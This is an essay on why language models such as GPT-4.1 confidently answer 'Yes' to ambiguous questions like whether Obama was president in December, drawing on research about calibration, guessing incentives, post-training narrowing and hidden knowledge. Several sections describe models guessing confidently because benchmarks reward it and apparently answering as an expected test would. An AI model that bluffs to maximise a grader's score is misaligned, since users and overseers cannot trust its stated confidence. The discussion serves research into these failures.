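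A rule of this kind removes answers in order from least to most confident. If the figures for GPT-4o held for the Obama question, a "Yes" at 99.9% would have a corrected confidence of about 84%. That is above the 77% mark, so the model would answer more often than decline. Declining would also be odd, since most people find the question easy.

### Asking which December

When it is unclear which December the user means, a model can reply with a clarifying question, as GPT-5 sometimes did with "Year?" But Goloburda and colleagues found that models rarely do this unprompted.

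The rewards described above don't encourage a model to ask for clarification. Under Damani and colleagues' formula, the reply "Which December?" would count as a wrong answer and score at most 0, while any answer with some chance of being right would score above 0 on average if the model's stated confidence matched that chance. Training with this reward would therefore favor guessing over asking, however ambiguous the question.

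A developer could give a model partial credit for asking a clarifying question. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and a clarifying question 0.8, asking gives a higher expected score whenever the chance of answering correctly is below 80%. But a model that gives the interpretation "any December" a weight of 98% estimates only a 2% risk of misunderstanding the user, so the same weighting that produces the odd answer also makes the model answer without asking.

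Training could correct those weights, because the reward would depend on what users meant rather than on the model's assumptions. But if nearly all users meant the latest December, the model would learn to answer "No" without a clarifying question, as most people presumably would. Clarifying questions are useful when users mean different things or when a mistake would have serious consequences.

### Changing the number, the answer or the wording

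Temperature scaling, ConfTuner and the distribution prompt mainly change the confidence attached to an answer. This can be useful when a person or program uses that confidence to make a decision. For example, a program that sends every answer below 90% to a person for checking would catch a "Yes" at 84% but not one at 94%. Someone who sees only the word "Yes" doesn't benefit from the change.

A method can change the answer itself only by changing how much weight the model gives each reading of the question. Rewarding the answer that users expected could do this, and so might giving the model the date.

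A model can also keep its answer and say which reading it has assumed. "Yes, in December 2016" is still an unusual reply to the Obama question, but it misleads nobody, and a user who meant last December can see immediately that the model assumed a different year. The model only has to name the year, so this works even if it has the wrong weights or doesn't notice that the question is ambiguous. A one-word limit prevents this, but a program that needs a one-word answer could request the year in a separate field.

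## Why models settle on answers people would not give

The weights that a model gives to different readings would be easier to change if we knew where they came from. Researchers and forum writers have suggested several causes, but most of these explain either why GPT-4.1 is nearly certain about Obama or why it is certain of "Yes". A complete explanation would cover both. It should also fit Jan Betley's impression that GPT-4o gives human-like answers to the month questions more often than GPT-4.1 does.

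### Rewards for guessing

Betley takes one suggestion from OpenAI. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models confidently state falsehoods because the usual ways of training and testing them reward guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in April 2026, is evidently the journal version, since it has the same four authors, much the same theorems and the same review of benchmarks, along with new experiments.

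The argument begins with next-token prediction. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a well-calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. The theory predicts no such errors for facts that appear many times, such as the capitals of countries, and models rarely get those wrong. The date Obama's presidency ended also appears many times, so this part of the argument gives no reason to expect a model to get it wrong.

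The rest of the argument is that scoring rewards guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, so guessing beats declining however small $p$ is. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth benchmark grades replies to real users from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer with factual errors. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods. Human raters may add to the problem, since they often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

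Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in the prompt what a wrong answer will cost. If the cost is $t/(1-t)$ points and declining scores 0, an answer with probability $p$ of being right earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$, so guessing pays only above a confidence of $t$.

| Threshold $t$ | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score of an answer that is 80% likely to be right |
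|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −1.0 |

The 2025 paper prints the cost at 75% as 2, but the formula gives 3, the figure in the *Nature* article.

The new experiments show how much telling a model about scoring can affect its answers. Kalai and colleagues asked two small OpenAI models the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark, once without mentioning scoring and once with a note that only right answers would earn credit.

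| Model | Prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Question and scoring | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Question and scoring | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without the note, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gave more than three times as many wrong answers. With the note, GPT-5-mini almost stopped declining to answer and was slightly more accurate than o4-mini. Four larger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, generally declined more often as the stated threshold rose. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, however, all four still scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question.

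These results show that guessing raises scores and that a prompt can change how much a model guesses, but not how much of the guessing comes from training. Damani and colleagues' experiment is better evidence of training's effect, because rewarding a model only for right answers worsened its calibration on unfamiliar questions.

Betley objects that the argument explains why models guess, but not why they guess differently from people. The objection is strong, because if graders usually mean the latest December, a reward for successful guessing should push a model towards the human answer. Kalai and colleagues also leave such questions out of their theory. In their example, a user asks about phones and means landlines, but the model answers about cellphones. Their definition of an error depends only on the prompt and the response, so it doesn't cover a meaning the user leaves unsaid.

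OpenAI's blog post about the paper, *Why language models hallucinate*, points out that models can avoid such falsehoods by declining to answer when they are uncertain. But a model that puts close to 100% probability on "Yes" is well above even the 90% threshold. Adding a 9-point penalty for wrong answers to Betley's prompt would test whether GPT-4.1 is as confident as it appears. If it is uncertain about the year but answers because of the pressure to do so, replies like "Unclear" should become more common. The ratio of "Yes" to "No" should stay about the same, because the penalty doesn't favor either reading.

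### Exam questions and trick questions

A commenter on *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?* suggests that models may guess what kind of test they are taking and give the answer that test would expect. The commenter would also answer "Adolf Hitler" to the question about the 7th of December if it came from a set of American history exams, because such exams mention Germany and that date mainly in connection with the Second World War. Newer models may have earned more of their rewards from automatic graders, and a one-word limit makes a question look as if it was written for an automatic grader.

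The thread calls this conjecture "very speculative". The evidence offered is an excerpt from GPT-5's reasoning about the Alabama question, in which the model assumes it has a test question without the accompanying context. The idea also fits GPT-4.1's answer "Enslaved", since slavery is a standard topic in American history courses.

This explanation fits the other answers less well. An exam is unlikely to ask whether mammoths were alive in December, and ChatGPT said "Yes" to that question even without a one-word limit. GPT-5's reasoning is also weak evidence about GPT-4.1, which answered without writing out any reasoning. Recognizing that context is missing would explain the reply "Year?", which GPT-5 often gave, but it does not obviously explain "Yes".

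Another commenter thinks that models treat the question as a possible trick, which is reasonable because Betley was testing them. This explanation, too, fits "Year?" better than "Yes".

Kalai and colleagues say that models are always in "exam mode", by which they mean that models guess when they should decline to answer. This differs from the idea that models mistake a user's question for an exam question, though the two sound similar.

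One could test the conjecture by asking a model the same question under a history exam heading and in a message from a friend, with no date in either. If the conjecture is right, the model should answer "No" to the message much more often. A friend's message might also lead the model to answer about the present, so a third version, perhaps a geography quiz, would help separate the two effects.

### Training text without dates

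Betley conjectures that models may find it hard to learn what people mean by a phrase like "in June". When someone writes it on Reddit, other users know that it means the most recent June. Betley assumes that training text has no dates attached, so a model can't tell how long ago the author wrote it or which June it was. A commenter adds that an undated page describing Obama as president could influence a model long after he left office.

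If this were the whole explanation, GPT-4o should have the same problem, because OpenAI presumably trained it on similar text. Betley raises this objection himself. GPT-4o's post-training may have made up for the missing dates while GPT-4.1's did not, but then the difference in post-training would be most of the explanation.

Another difficulty is that replacing Obama with George Washington gives the same answer, though few web pages can describe Washington as the current president. Undated text also doesn't prevent a model from learning roughly when the present is, as van Adrichem and colleagues' study of verb tenses showed.

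A weaker version of the conjecture could still be true. A model might be able to roughly estimate the current date but rarely use it to fill in a missing year, because its training text seldom showed how a writer's "June" relates to the date of writing. The best test would be to train two small models on the same documents, with the publication date at the top of each document for only one of them. If the conjecture is right, then when the prompt includes a date, the model trained with dates should give more human-like answers to the month questions than the other model. Adding today's date to GPT-4.1's prompt would be much easier, but it could change the answer under almost any of the explanations, since it draws attention to the present.

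### Was there ever a December when he was president?

Betley also suggests, and labels "very speculative", that training on mathematics and code makes models treat unclear questions as questions of logic. Let $O(d)$ mean that Obama was president in December of year $d$. The two readings are then

$$\exists d\; O(d) \qquad \text{and} \qquad O(d_{\text{latest}})$$

The formula on the left is true if $O(d)$ is true for at least one year $d$. A single December is enough, so the answer is "Yes". The formula on the right is about one particular December, and the answer is "No".

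Unlike the reward for guessing, this conjecture predicts which way a model will answer: "Yes" for Obama, Washington and the mammoths, without any factual mistake. It would also explain why newer models give such answers more often, if their developers trained them more heavily on mathematics and code. Gemini's reasoning about the mammoths fits too, since it describes the question as "a matter of logic more than a specific historical fact". However, the reasoning a model writes isn't always what produced its answer.

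The main evidence against it is that models don't read all such questions this way. GPT-4.1 didn't when asked about the 12th of December, and neither did ChatGPT when asked about mainland mammoths.

Researchers could measure how often a model uses the logical reading by asking it separately whether mammoths were alive in December and whether they were extinct in December, since only that reading allows "Yes" to both. To test whether training on mathematics and code causes this reading, they could train one copy of an open-weight model on mathematics and code and another on ordinary conversation, then ask both copies such pairs of questions.

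### Strong associations

Betley attributes the answer about the 7th of December to Pearl Harbor. The LessWrong user who tested other extinct animals attributes the mammoth answer to the many news stories about Wrangel Island. In both explanations, part of the question is so strongly linked to something in the training text that the link outweighs the rest of the question.

That user believes that models generally favor whatever is common in text. For example, he asked ChatGPT which films "Harrison Ford, not the Star Wars one" had acted in. A silent-film actor had the same name, but ChatGPT listed *Raiders of the Lost Ark* and other films with the *Star Wars* actor.

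In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested errors like this on a larger scale, with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both scientists except for one decisive fact. Their illustration describes a physicist who made major contributions but did not formulate special relativity, which rules out Einstein and leaves Enrico Fermi. The researchers also asked about the decisive fact separately for each scientist, to see whether the model knew it.

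| Model | Wrong answers: less reasoning | Wrong answers: more reasoning | Errors where the model knew both facts: less reasoning | Errors where the model knew both facts: more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 6.2% | 61% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 10.6% | 55% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 2.5% | 3.1% | 78% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 10.3% | 58% | 53% |

In many of the errors, the model chose the wrong scientist even though it could answer both factual questions separately. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, no model was wrong more than 3.4% of the time, and six of the eight configurations made no mistakes. The models could compare facts in the prompt, but they often failed to recall and apply the decisive fact on their own.

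Hu and colleagues explain this with a weighted sum much like the one for readings. The weights depend on how often a cue, such as special relativity, appears with a particular association in the training text. In the simplest case, if the misleading pairing is ten times as common as the right one, the wrong answer is about ten times as likely as the right one, giving it a probability of about 91%. However, they assume that the wording of the prompt doesn't change the relative odds of the two answers, which is close to assuming the result. Outsiders also can't count these pairings in the training text of closed models.

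Hu and colleagues found evidence against the simplest version of the popularity idea, that models pick the more famous candidate. The wrong scientist was the more famous of the two in 61% of the questions but in only 45% to 57% of the errors, so errors were less likely when the wrong scientist was more famous. They conclude that links to a specific award, institution or field matter more than fame.

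The main objection to explaining the answers to the month questions by association is that the pattern also holds for Obama and Washington, and in any month. Neither president has a special connection with December, and an association with Pearl Harbor doesn't fit GPT-5's answers about Germany.

Defenders of the idea could reply that the link between Obama and the presidency is strong enough to outweigh "in December". The question "Was Barack Obama still serving as a senator in December?" would test this. He was a senator in three Decembers, from 2005 to 2007, so a model that answers "Yes" when the statement was true in any December should be as confident as before. But text about Obama mentions his presidency far more often than his time in the Senate, so if the strength of the link decides the answer, the probability of "Yes" should be lower.

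### A narrower range of answers after post-training

Post-training tends to concentrate a model's probability on fewer answers, which may explain why the model gives "Yes" a probability close to 100% rather than only mildly preferring it.

In November 2022, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer janus described how text-davinci-002, a post-trained relative of GPT-3, kept giving nearly the same answers to open-ended prompts. When asked for a random number between 0 and 100, it strongly favored 97. The post at first attributed this to training on human ratings, but OpenAI had trained the model by a different method.

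Later measurements support this observation. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) studied wrong answers to questions that a model could otherwise answer correctly. In one test, the small open-weight model Mistral-7B gave about 20% of these wrong answers a first-token probability of at least 0.5. Its post-trained version gave about 20% of them a probability of at least 0.9. The drop in calibration that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) found fits the same pattern, as does the narrower range of diagnoses in the experiment by Puri and colleagues (2026).

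Kalai and colleagues explain why models are usually better calibrated before post-training. Next-token prediction penalizes a model according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual text. If the model's high probabilities were too high overall, scaling them down would reduce the penalty, so training tends to remove the error. Post-training often uses other rewards, which may not correct overconfidence in this way.

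Some invented numbers show how much narrowing could do. Suppose a model gives "Yes" 70% before post-training, which means odds of 7 to 3. If post-training raises the odds to the fifth power, as lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.2 would do, then

$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^5 \approx 69, \qquad P(\text{yes}) \approx \frac{69}{70} \approx 98.6\%$$

A model that starts with 30% for "Yes" would end up at 1.4%. Like temperature scaling, this kind of narrowing never changes which answer is most likely, so it could explain GPT-4.1's confidence in "Yes" only if "Yes" was already ahead for some other reason. Real post-training also rewards particular answers, so it can change which answer is most likely.

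This explanation is compatible with GPT-4o's more human answers, because narrowing would make a model that leans towards "No" more certain of "No". But narrowing doesn't always make a model nearly certain, as GPT-5's 50% on the German question shows.

Researchers could test whether narrowing is the cause by asking an open-weight model the month questions before and after post-training. If it is, "Yes" should be the more likely answer in both versions, but by a much smaller margin before post-training. If "No" is more likely before post-training, then post-training must have changed which answer is more likely. OpenAI hasn't released GPT-4.1 without post-training, so outsiders would have to find an open-weight model that gives similar answers.

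### Better answers that a model does not give

A model may know a better answer than the one it gives confidently. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models hold more factual knowledge than their answers reveal. The study used three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers and added the right one if it hadn't come up.

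They then scored every answer in several ways. Some scores, including P(True), used only the model's output probabilities. Another came from a probe they had trained on the model's internal vectors to recognize right answers. They defined knowledge of a fact, $K$, as the share of right-wrong answer pairs in which the right answer scores higher.

One question asks which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. These are the scores from Gemma 2:

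| Answer | Right? | Token probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| $K$ | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. By token probability, "Volvo" ranks above three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" ranks above none, so $K$ is 3/8. The probe ranks both right answers above all the wrong ones, although the model would answer "BMW" about three quarters of the time.

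Averaged over the three models, $K$ was 40% higher with the probe than with the best of the other scores, but the gap ranged from 14% in Llama to 57% in Gemma. In 7.2% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answers above every wrong one even though no right answer had appeared in the 1,000 samples. So a model could still have the right answer even if it gave a wrong one with high confidence or repeated it a thousand times.

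This evidence is limited because a probe can find information in a model's vectors that the model doesn't use when it answers. The method also requires so much computing that Gekhman and colleagues didn't test larger models.

Simhi and colleagues showed more directly that models had the knowledge to answer correctly. They picked trivia and search-engine questions that a model answered correctly in repeated runs, then put a short text and a worked example before each question. In one version of the text, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, which contains deliberate spelling mistakes, two students take a hard test on which guessing is better than leaving a blank. Both versions led models to answer some of these questions incorrectly.

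The researchers counted an error as confident if the model's confidence was above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. In the results they plot for Mistral, between 10% and 40% of errors met this standard. These are shares of the errors, not of all answers, so they don't measure how often a model will be confidently wrong.

Confident errors recurred on the same questions more often than chance would predict. For Llama on trivia questions, 27% of the questions with a confident error under either text had one under both, compared with less than 4% when errors were chosen at random. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma was at least as confident in its errors as the 9-billion one. The child's request, which doesn't mention guessing, also produced confident errors, so the incentive in the test that rewards guessing doesn't seem to be the only cause.

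Both studies use questions with one right answer, whereas the Obama question can be read in more than one way. If GPT-4.1 has learned something that it fails to use on the Obama question, it is probably which reading people would choose rather than a fact. A simple check would be to ask GPT-4.1, in a separate conversation, which December most people would take the question to mean. If it answers that they would mean the latest one but still answers "Yes" to the question itself, it has learned the human convention and isn't applying it. If it answers that most people would mean any December, it is also wrong about how people read the question.
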